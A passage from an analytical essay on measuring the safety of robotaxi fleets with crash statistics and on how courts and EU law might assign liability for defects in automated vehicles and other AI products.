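Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could cancel their own benefit by putting more traffic on the road. Waymo answers that overall mileage would have to grow by more than 80% for that to happen. The arithmetic doesn't support this figure. If robotaxis crash 80% less often per mile, they increase total crashes only if they drive more than five miles for every human mile they replace. But if they make trips that nobody would otherwise have made, every mile of those trips adds crash risk.

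A less obvious mistake is to compare rates that have different numerators. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is 24% better than human drivers on that comparison, but looks 32% worse when compared with the crash rate, the figure usually given in official summaries.

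### Compared with whom

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that alcohol was a factor in 29% of fatal crashes. Suppose drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles. Sober drivers would then cover 99% of miles and account for 71% of fatal crashes, so their fatal crash rate per mile would be about 0.72 times the average. A fleet that is 20% safer than the average driver would be about 12% more dangerous than a sober driver.

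Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. The average driver is the right comparator for estimating how road deaths would change if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of drivers. It is a weak comparator for deciding whether a company took enough care, because courts do not excuse drivers for being safer than a drunk driver. Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Studies of insurers' claims data use another comparator, drivers of recent car models.

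The human record also changes over time. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. An automated fleet with a steady rate of 1.2 would have been safer than human drivers in 2021 but more dangerous than them in 2025.

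### How much a death weighs

A single rate also needs a rule for weighting harms of different severity, and statistics can't determine the weights. Suppose that over some distance human drivers cause 100 minor injuries and 1 death, while an automated fleet causes 60 minor injuries and 2 deaths. The fleet causes far fewer harms in total, 62 against 101. But if a death counts as much as *w* minor injuries, the weighted totals are 60 + 2*w* for the fleet and 100 + *w* for the humans, so the fleet is worse whenever *w* is above 40.

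Waymo publishes separate rates for several levels of severity, so it does not have to choose how much weight to give each level. Each rate includes everything worse. For example, one category is "serious injury or worse" because, if it left out deaths, a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to reduce serious injuries. However, this category still counts a death and a shattered leg as one event each.

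### From a count to an interval

Once these choices are made, chance still has to be dealt with. If crashes happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, the number of them in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a count of *x* events in *n* miles, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the rate is

(x ± 1.96√x) / n

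The approximation works well when *x* is above about 30, and exact formulas exist for smaller counts.

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 4.06 × 50, or about 203, crashes in the IIHS study. They had 64. The square root of 64 is 8, and going twice that on either side gives an interval of 48 to 80 crashes, which is 61% to 76% fewer than expected. The study's own interval, from a slightly different formula, is 60% to 75%. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on about 900,000 crashes, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap of this size. Waymo drives more in some of the four cities than in others, which could bias the comparison. Multiplying each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes instead of 203, and a reduction of 67%.

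A rate based on few events is imprecise, as the Austin result shows. Waymo's rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, based on 2 crashes when the human rate predicts 1.9. The exact interval runs from 87% lower to nearly four times as high.

All these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The Poisson formula assumes that crashes are independent, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, and a bad update or a citywide power cut can cause problems for hundreds of them on the same day.

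### Why 50 million miles prove little about deaths

After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. Fifty million miles are plenty for measuring crashes in general but nearly useless for measuring deaths.

The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 50 million miles of human driving would produce about half a death on average. Waymo's cars had none over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about 60% of the time.

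With no events at all, the square-root formula breaks down and gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three replaces it. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* miles is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

3 / n

For 50 million miles, the bound is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate. The same rule applies to any system that has not failed yet. If a medical model has made no fatal error in 1,000 cases, its fatal error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

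Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, set out this problem in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the US death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and asked how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Their answer depends on what "prove" means:

- A fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one.
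- Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths.
- A fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before putting them on sale.

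Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Waymo (2026) counted 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and its running total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. It now drives about as far in three months as it did in the whole period of the IIHS study. But by the time it approached 275 million miles, the human death rate had fallen to 1.02 per 100 million miles, and the distance needed without a death had grown to 294 million. With one death, the distance needed is about 465 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because it thinks it has driven too few miles to judge them.

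The estimate of billions of miles assumes a small improvement over human drivers. A fleet that was 80% less deadly than human drivers would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it is safer within about 580 million miles, according to an exact Poisson calculation using Kalra and Paddock's human fatality rate. At its present pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027. A modest improvement might take decades to confirm, and the software would have changed many times by then.

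In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one writer objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Real developers have design reviews and tests that justify some confidence before the first trip. The writer had reworked the calculation with colleagues to include such confidence, and still found strong claims hard to prove. How confident people should be after a run of safe driving depends heavily on how confident they had reason to be beforehand. This seems the right way to think about Waymo's count of zero deaths. A fleet with 81% fewer injury crashes is unlikely to be six times as deadly, but this conclusion comes from knowledge of how injuries and deaths are related, and the count adds very little.

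Kalra told Congress in 2017 that safety would probably be easy to demonstrate once the cars were in wide use. She was right about injuries, but demonstrating safety this way exposed other people on the road to the cars before anyone could know how safe they were.

### Two measurements of the same fleet

Waymo's own figures to June 2026 look better than the IIHS ones. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The second figure compares about 3 crashes with an expected 58, and an exact interval puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. Overall, the two sources agree closely on injuries, since Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer. They differ much more in individual cities, as the figures for San Francisco show:

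| San Francisco, crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes, 2022–2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes with an injury, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, crashes with an injury, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

The human injury rate in the last row is five times the one above it. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68, raising it by 47%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the dense, dangerous districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places that Waymo's cars didn't serve. Waymo's weighting makes sense, because a taxi in a city centre should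 not have to match drivers in a quiet suburb, but an outsider can carry out the IIHS method with fewer assumptions. Waymo's cars also have a higher injury rate in Waymo's version, because it counts every alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers first removed incidents that they thought nobody would report.

Both analyses rely on the crash reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. Their agreement is good evidence that the comparison is sound, but it can't show that the reports are complete.

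Both also leave out freeways. In November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California had called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The regulator's judgment did not contradict the record, because hundreds of millions of miles on city streets provide very little evidence of how a car behaves in a construction zone at 65 miles per hour.

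### What an average hides

US road deaths fell by 6% between 2020 and 2025, according to TRIP, while deaths of cyclists rose by 29%. An automated system can produce the same pattern in one update. Suppose a new version of a model halves the error rate from 2% to 1% over 1,000,000 decisions. It could have done so by cutting the rate to 0.5% for nine-tenths of the people while raising it to 5.5% for everyone else:

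| Group | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 people | 18,000 (2%) | 4,500 (0.5%) |
| 100,000 people | 2,000 (2%) | 5,500 (5.5%) |
| Everyone | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |

An auditor who checks 1,000 decisions at random will see about 100 from the smaller group and find 5 or 6 errors among them, where the old rate would produce 2. With 5 errors, the exact interval runs from 1.6% to 11.7%, so the auditor can't rule out that the error rate is still 2%. An auditor who checks 10,000 decisions will find about 55 errors in 1,000 from the smaller group. The interval is then roughly 4% to 7%, which is entirely above the old rate and makes the harm clear.

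The IIHS study has too few cyclist crashes to show whether Waymo's rate is above or below the human one. These were the only type of crash in which Waymo's measured rate was higher, by 19%. This matters because, under some legal tests, shifting risk onto vulnerable road users is objectionable even when the total falls. But there were only 3 such crashes, compared with 2.5 expected at the human rate, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger and later dataset has 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected.

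An auditor who checks enough groups will almost certainly find one that looks bad by chance. If a model treats 20 groups identically and the auditor tests each at the usual 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. The auditor then needs almost twice as much data from every group to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference. Naming the most important groups in advance limits the number of tests and stops a developer from searching for the groups in which its system looks best.

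The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Five age bands, two sexes and six ethnic groups make 60 groups. If an auditor wants 1,000 checked decisions from each, that is 60,000 checks, or $600,000 at $10 each. Simple random sampling would cost far more, because the auditor would have to check about 100,000 decisions to get 1,000 from a group that makes up 1% of patients. Checking a model that reads scans may also mean waiting years to see who falls ill. A small clinic can't pay for this, so the developer is usually better placed to do it, because it can pool data from many clinics.

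### Old miles and new software

Unlike a human driver, who is still roughly the same driver after thirty years, a fleet may have driven most of its 271 million miles with software that no longer runs in any car. Waymo pools the data from all its releases and says that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Splitting the data would weaken the statistics, but that alone doesn't show that the pooled record reflects the current software.

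Suppose Waymo replaced its software every month. Each release would cover about 17 million miles. If no one died, the rule of three would show only that the release's death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 17 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more frequent, so they reveal more in a month. At Waymo's average of 0.67 per million miles, a release would have about 11, compared with 64 for human drivers by Waymo's benchmark. One month is therefore enough to show that a release is much safer than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the release before it. If an update raised the injury crash rate by 50%, the fleet would typically have about 17 injury crashes in a month, but an unchanged fleet would have 17 or more about 7% of the time by chance.

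Charts that add up the evidence after every event can help detect a problem sooner, but they can't provide more information than the miles driven contain. Developers therefore also test each version of the software before releasing it. Waymo has reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Kalra described another method, "shadow mode", in which new software makes decisions but doesn't carry them out while a person drives the car, so that engineers can compare the two. Both methods provide evidence about the current version within weeks, but they depend on a simulation that the developer built or on guesses about what would have happened next.

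How much an old record still counts after a software update depends on what the update changed. A new voice for the passenger announcements doesn't affect the record, but a new network for detecting pedestrians does, at least where pedestrians are involved. A regulator that wants to rely on miles driven with earlier software needs to know what each release changed, and only the developer can tell it.

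### When developers aim at the measure

When regulators use a number to decide whether a company may keep selling its product, the company has a reason to improve the number by any available means. US regulators measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

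Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jennifer Nash examined the Volkswagen case in *The Law of the Test* (2017). Emission limits are a form of performance-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a result and lets companies decide how to reach it. Economists like this approach because companies can find the cheapest method. But the regulator can't observe the result everywhere, so it relies on a test, and companies then design their products to pass it. Coglianese and Nash point out that makers of diesel truck engines had already settled with the US government in 1998, before the Volkswagen case, over engines that passed the laboratory test but polluted far more on the motorway. Many ways of designing for a test are also legal, which makes the practice harder to stop than fraud.

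A crash rate from public roads is harder to fake than a laboratory result, because the company doesn't control the other drivers. But a company could still lower its rate without making any passenger safer, by sending empty cars around quiet streets at night to add low-risk miles. Waymo removes some of this advantage by weighting its human comparator by district, but it can't adjust for time of day because it lacks human mileage data by hour. Companies can also report crashes vaguely or incompletely. Teoh and colleagues complain that nearly all the crash accounts they read contained redactions, and that "minor damage" could mean many things. Cruise did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and later signed a consent order with NHTSA.

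Companies also choose whether to be measured. Waymo is the only operator whose mileage the IIHS researchers could use, and nothing obliges it to keep publishing if its results get worse. In its review of a fatal Tesla crash, NHTSA reported that Teslas with Autopilot had 40% fewer airbag-deployment crashes than Teslas without it. Kalra objected that the agency gave no mileage for either group, so nobody could tell whether the difference meant anything.

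Compulsory mileage reports, broken down by month, place and type of operation as Teoh and colleagues recommend, would close that gap. Volkswagen's case suggests that an outsider should also take some of the measurements, at times and places the company cannot predict. Some results will remain too rare or too expensive to measure. Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that in such cases a regulator can require companies to plan how they will control their risks, keep records of what they did and open those records to inspection.

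## Judging a whole fleet or product line defective

A court can also use a record of many decisions to decide who pays for an injury. Under product liability, a branch of tort law, a manufacturer pays when its defective product injures someone. In principle, the claimant doesn't have to show that anybody was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. Every copy of a product shares a design defect, so a ruling on one copy is in effect a ruling on the whole product line.

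### What counts as a defect

US courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what its maker intended. A ladder that tips over because its designer made it too narrow has a design defect, and so does every other ladder of that model. A drug sold without a warning that it reacts badly with alcohol has a warning defect.

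A wrong answer from a trained model is rarely a manufacturing defect. The copy that misses a malignant mole has the same weights as the copies that catch other cancers, so it is what the developer meant to ship. Warnings may help a doctor who reads them, but they don't protect a pedestrian from a self-driving car. Most disputes about a model's decisions therefore concern its design, and courts have two main tests for design defects.

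Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The European version uses the safety the public is entitled to expect, so a judge can set the standard even where the public has no definite expectation. The test works well for a car that drives into a parked fire engine but badly for a model that misses 6% of melanomas, because ordinary people don't know how many a good model should miss.

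Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, and in many US states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design. The test is Learned Hand's formula applied to a whole product line. If fitting a $300 thermal camera to 100,000 cars would cost $30 million and prevent crashes costing $50 million, a design without the camera is defective.

### Wagner's fleet and Geistfeld's factor of two

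Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, points out in *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that software and people make different mistakes. His example is a Tesla that drove under a white lorry in bright sunlight in 2016 because its software had not recognised the lorry. Almost any human driver would have braked. But software doesn't drive drunk or speed, so it avoids many crashes that people cause. One crash that a human driver would probably have avoided therefore doesn't show that a car is unreasonably dangerous, or that people would drive more safely overall.

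If courts compared the software with a human driver in each crash, they would hold the manufacturer liable for the baffling crashes and give it no credit for the ones the software prevented. *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (Wagner, 2019) proposes a system-wide defect test instead. A court would ask whether the whole fleet running the same algorithm causes an unreasonable number of accidents. Whether the car could have avoided the particular accident would be irrelevant. *Robot Liability*, Wagner's summary of the argument on Oxford Law Blogs, adds that the manufacturer should bear the liability instead of the car's user because it may be the only party able to prevent these accidents.

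Wagner still wants manufacturers to face the individual accidents their cars cause, because a cluster of similar ones can expose a flaw. He thinks public agencies are best placed to notice such clusters. In 2022 he also wrote that a manufacturer is liable when an accident results from the "negligence" of its driving software. That sounds more like a judgment about one crash than about a fleet, and it fits awkwardly with the test.

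Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, came to a similar view in 2017. NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* explains that he noticed the whole fleet shares what each car learns, and concluded that a single driver, the operating system, in effect drives all the cars. When a fully working system crashes, a court should therefore look at the fleet's performance, regardless of the circumstances of the crash.

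Geistfeld also argues that a manufacturer meets its duty to design the system safely if testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer must warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it can do by telling them the annual premium that insurers calculate from the fleet's data. It would still be liable for broken hardware, programming errors, designs that favour the car's occupants over bystanders and, with some limits, hacking.

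Pre-market testing looks like a weak part of this scheme because it can show that a fleet is twice as safe as human drivers for crashes in general, but not for deaths. A fleet with the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo would need to drive roughly 15 million miles to show that it crashes less than half as often as people do. To show the same for deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 590 million miles without a death.

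In a trained network, a programming error is also hard to distinguish from the remaining risk of a working system. If a car fails to see white lorries because its training data contained too few of them, no programmer wrote a faulty line. The manufacturer would have to pay if a court called this an error, but not if the court treated it as part of the normal performance of a system that does well on average.

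### When only the safest fleet passes

A court needs a benchmark to decide whether a number of accidents is unreasonable. If the benchmark is human drivers, a company can sell cars that are three times as dangerous as its rival's, as long as they are safer than people. Comparing algorithms with each other avoids this, but Wagner himself points out that only products with the best algorithm would then meet the standard, and every other manufacturer would have to pay for all the accidents its products cause. He finds it hard to see how fair competition could survive under such a rule.

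Suppose fleet A has 1.0 crashes per million miles, fleet B has 1.1, and each crash costs $100,000. If A meets the standard and B is defective, A's maker pays nothing and B's maker pays $110,000 per million miles, although B caused only $10,000 more harm than A over that distance. The difference in crash rates might also be due to chance. Over 100 million miles each, the fleets would have 100 and 110 crashes, and two equally safe fleets with 210 crashes between them would differ by at least 10 about half the time.

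Since 1985, EU product liability rules have provided that a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. This keeps B's maker from losing automatically, but it doesn't set how much worse than A a fleet can be before it counts as defective.

A court could allow a margin and call a fleet defective only if its crash rate is, say, 50% above the best fleet's. Small differences and bad luck would then matter less. But the margin only moves the point where liability jumps, since a fleet 49% above the best would still pay nothing and one 51% above it would pay for everything.

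Making each company pay only for its excess harm would remove the sudden jump in liability. B's maker would pay 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of every claim, for a total equal to the $10,000 of extra harm. This gives it a sensible incentive to improve. But a person with a $100,000 injury would receive about $9,000, so the rule is much better at encouraging safety than at compensating the injured.

*Ten Times Safer*, from the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, proposes a fixed standard that any number of companies can meet. An automated fleet must be ten times safer than human drivers overall and no worse than them in any single operating domain, meaning a type of road or driving conditions. As evidence that the standard is realistic, it cites Waymo's reductions of 94% in serious-injury crashes and 82% in all injury crashes. But Waymo meets the tenfold requirement only for serious-injury crashes,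 which fell by a factor of nearly 17, while all injury crashes fell by a factor of less than 6. A fixed standard also goes out of date, because companies that have met it gain nothing in court by improving further.

The most promising solution is to ask what B's maker could have done. If it could have matched A by buying a better sensor for less than the cost of the harm prevented, B's design is defective. If A's advantage comes from ten years of driving data that nobody else can buy, B's design is not defective. Several companies can meet this standard at once, and the safest can still fail it by ignoring a cheap improvement. This test is the ordinary requirement of a reasonable alternative design, with crash rates as evidence. However, B's maker holds most of the evidence about what it could have done and at what cost.

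### A careful human in the same seat

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, would judge each crash separately. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver", because software can't owe anyone a duty of care. A victim could then sue the manufacturer in negligence for any driving that would be negligent in a human, and the manufacturer could use a human driver's usual defences, such as the victim's own carelessness.

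Under Koopman and Widen's reasonable-driver test, a court compares the car with an attentive and unimpaired human in the same situation. If the car did at least as well as that driver would have, the manufacturer owes nothing. If it did worse and someone was hurt as a result, the manufacturer pays, however good the fleet's record is. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they also argue that this test handles everyday crashes more cheaply than product liability does. A claim that a car ran a red light needs little more than the car's log and the traffic code, without the experts who would have to examine the software in a design claim.

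Suppose a fleet has 30 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. A careful human would have avoided 10 of the 30. Each crash injures one person outside the car, who loses $100,000, and none involves broken hardware or a programming error. For the comparison between algorithms, suppose a rival's fleet would have had 20 crashes over the same distance.

| Test | Who receives compensation | Manufacturer pays | Victims bear |
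|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide test, compared with human drivers | Nobody | $0 | $3 million |
| Geistfeld's test, if pre-market data predicted the 30 crashes and buyers had a proper warning | Nobody | $0 | $3 million |
| System-wide test, compared with the rival | All 30, in full | $3 million | $0 |
| Payment for excess harm over the rival | All 30, one third each | $1 million | $2 million |
| Reasonable-driver test | 10, in full | $1 million | $2 million |

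Under the system-wide test, the manufacturer owes either nothing or $3 million depending on the comparator, even though the cars drove the same way. The reasonable-driver test and the excess-harm rule both cost the manufacturer $1 million, but only because of the numbers in this example. Under the reasonable-driver test, ten people recover their full losses, while the excess-harm rule gives about $33,000 to each of the 30 people hit, including 20 whom even a careful human driver would have hit.

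The table leaves out the 70 crashes that were avoided. The people who would have been hurt in them can't know that they were spared and will never come to court.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should cause no more total harm than human drivers (a "positive risk balance"), but they deny that this is enough. Their best-known objection is that a good average could excuse negligent driving. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A clean record is no defence for a human driver, and they see no reason to treat a computer driver differently.

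People also object to shifting risk onto the vulnerable. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all US cars become automated overnight and that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. The example shows that people care about who dies and how, as well as how many.

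A third problem is what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose an old car without automatic emergency braking has 100 crashes over some distance, and a new car with it has 80. Turning on the new car's self-driving software raises this to 90. The manufacturer can truthfully say that its automated car crashes 10% less often than the old one, but the software makes the new car crash 12.5% more often. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis which estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

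Koopman proposes replacing the single average with several thresholds, all of which a fleet must meet. They include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, defensive driving as good as a competent professional's, and obedience to traffic rules except where a reasonable driver would depart from them.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, already works partly in this way. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), NHTSA treats a safety defect as a specific behaviour or flaw that it can link to a pattern of losses. It has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces total harm. One recall covered driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Another followed at least 14 crashes into emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. Koopman observes that NHTSA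 also doesn't recall a car just for crashing more often than others if nobody can identify a reason. A fleet can therefore have a dangerous pattern of behaviour despite a good average safety record, or a poor average record without such a pattern.

### What each side can answer

Supporters of a system-wide test can answer several of these objections by choosing a better baseline. Koopman's imaginary fleet, with 10,000 deaths instead of 40,000, would easily pass a test that requires deaths to be halved. But software that stops at red lights is an obvious alternative design, and 10,000 deaths is unreasonable compared with the toll of a fleet that uses it. Comparing alternative designs also exposes a risk subsidy, because the simplest improvement is to sell the new car with its self-driving software switched off. Geistfeld's separate duty towards bystanders partly addresses the shifting of risk,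 and a court could also examine the record group by group, although small groups yield little data.

The reasonable-driver test has a weakness too: used alone, it gives companies no reason to make cars that drive better than a careful human, which is supposed to be the point of the technology. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van half a second before impact. No human could react in time, but a rival's car would have detected the child's feet under the van and braked. The manufacturer would owe nothing under this test, even if the sensor its car lacked cost $50. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability available to claimants alongside this test.

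Courts may also find it hard to agree on what a careful human would have done. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes the dispute over a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Koopman criticizes that model in general for starting only once a conflict is visible. A careful driver who sees a chaotic crowd of pedestrians slows down before any of them steps into the road. Both accounts of reasonable driving are plausible, and they can lead to opposite verdicts.

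Human drivers get no credit for the crashes they prevent, which weakens Wagner's complaint that companies get none either. If carelessness caused 60 of the 100 human crashes in the example, drivers and their insurers would owe $6 million, while the automated fleet would owe $1 million under the reasonable-driver test. A safer fleet can therefore be cheaper to insure even if the company pays for its worst mistakes.

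The disagreement is about crashes that a careful human would have avoided but that the manufacturer could not have prevented at reasonable cost. Making the manufacturer pay for these will not produce a better design, and calling the design defective seems wrong. But the victim was hit by a car that did something no licensed driver may do, and would have had a claim against a human who did it. Koopman and Widen have the better argument about who should pay, although Wagner's account of what a defect is is more convincing than theirs.

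### Pacemakers and hips

Koopman and Widen are right that courts don't excuse drivers on the basis of statistics, but courts have long used group statistics in claims about medical implants. Like a model, an implant has thousands of nearly identical copies in use, and some fail. It is often hard to tell whether a particular implant is defective.

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that if a production group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the group as defective. The manufacturer had found that a sealing component in some pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some defibrillators could stick. Surgeons replaced devices from the affected groups, and German health insurers sued to recover the cost. Nobody had shown that the patients' own devices had the fault. The court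 held that this wasn't necessary, because patients who depend on such a device are entitled to expect a very high level of safety. It also held that the cost of replacement surgery counts as damage if the surgery is needed to overcome the defect.

A patient with a sound pacemaker could therefore have a claim because of the group it came from. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), group statistics had the opposite effect. More than 300 people sued in England over a hip implant whose metal ball and socket rub together and release tiny metal particles. In some patients the particles damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to operate again to replace the implant, a procedure called a revision.

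The claimants argued that the tendency to shed harmful particles was itself a defect. The judge disagreed, because all artificial hips shed debris and some fail early. The claimants had to prove that this hip carried a materially greater risk of failing within ten years than the comparable hips in use when it went on sale. They couldn't, so even people with serious injuries lost. The data also had a flaw that owners of AI systems should recognise, because surgeons looked for problems more often and operated sooner after regulators issued warnings about metal hips. This raised the revision rate even if the hips were no worse.

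The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in *Hastings v Finsbury* (2022), an appeal from Scotland about another metal-on-metal hip. The parties agreed that the hip should be no less safe than the existing non-metal-on-metal hips that surgeons would otherwise have used. John Hastings relied on doctors' general concerns about metal-on-metal hips, official warnings that cited high revision rates, and the manufacturer's withdrawal of the product. The court held that later and better statistical analysis had undermined this evidence, and that he had not proved a defect.

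These two cases also bear on Wagner's difficulty, because both courts compared the hips with established alternatives, a standard several manufacturers can meet at once, and neither required a hip to equal the best on the market. But this approach requires the claimant to produce reliable statistics about a whole product line. The hip claimants had data to argue about because surgeons record revisions in national registries. A person injured by a new AI system may have only the data its developer chooses to publish.

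### Europe's new rules for software

The EU has tried to lighten this burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 rules, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the new rules apply to products that go on sale or into service after 8 December, so the old rules still cover earlier products.

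The Directive settles a dispute over whether software is a product by defining it as one, including AI systems but excluding free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court assessing this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A company that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It is also responsible for defects that arise while the product is still under its control, including those caused by a bad update or the lack of a necessary security update. As before, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and this rule now covers better updates too.

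The Directive's preamble also preserves the approach of *Boston Scientific*. If a product carries an especially high risk, as a life-sustaining medical device does, a court may find it defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a software version is identical, so a court might one day treat the version as a series. Proving a defect in one copy would then establish it for every user, but each user would still have to show that the defect caused damage.

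Claimants can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer if they first present a plausible case. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose that evidence or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe three further presumptions:

- If an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, the court presumes a defect.
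- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. A car that drives into a parked ambulance in daylight has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so the victim needs no fleet data. A model that misses an unusual melanoma probably hasn't malfunctioned obviously, so the patient would have to rely on the developer's test results and the presumption for complex cases. The Directive therefore allows courts to consider both the single act and the record. It doesn't specify whether a manufacturer can rebut the presumption in the ambulance case by proving that its fleet crashes 70%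 less often than people do. If courts accept that defence, they will be applying something close to Wagner's test, and if they reject it, something close to Koopman and Widen's.

*All Agents Created Equal?*, a critique of the Directive, argues that it doesn't address what a defect is in a system that learned its behaviour from data, or whether anyone could have avoided or discovered it. Discovery matters because the development risk defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that knows its model gets 6% of cases wrong can hardly claim that errors in general were undiscoverable, but it might claim this about one unusual kind of error. Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping the defence, according to Freeman and colleagues, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

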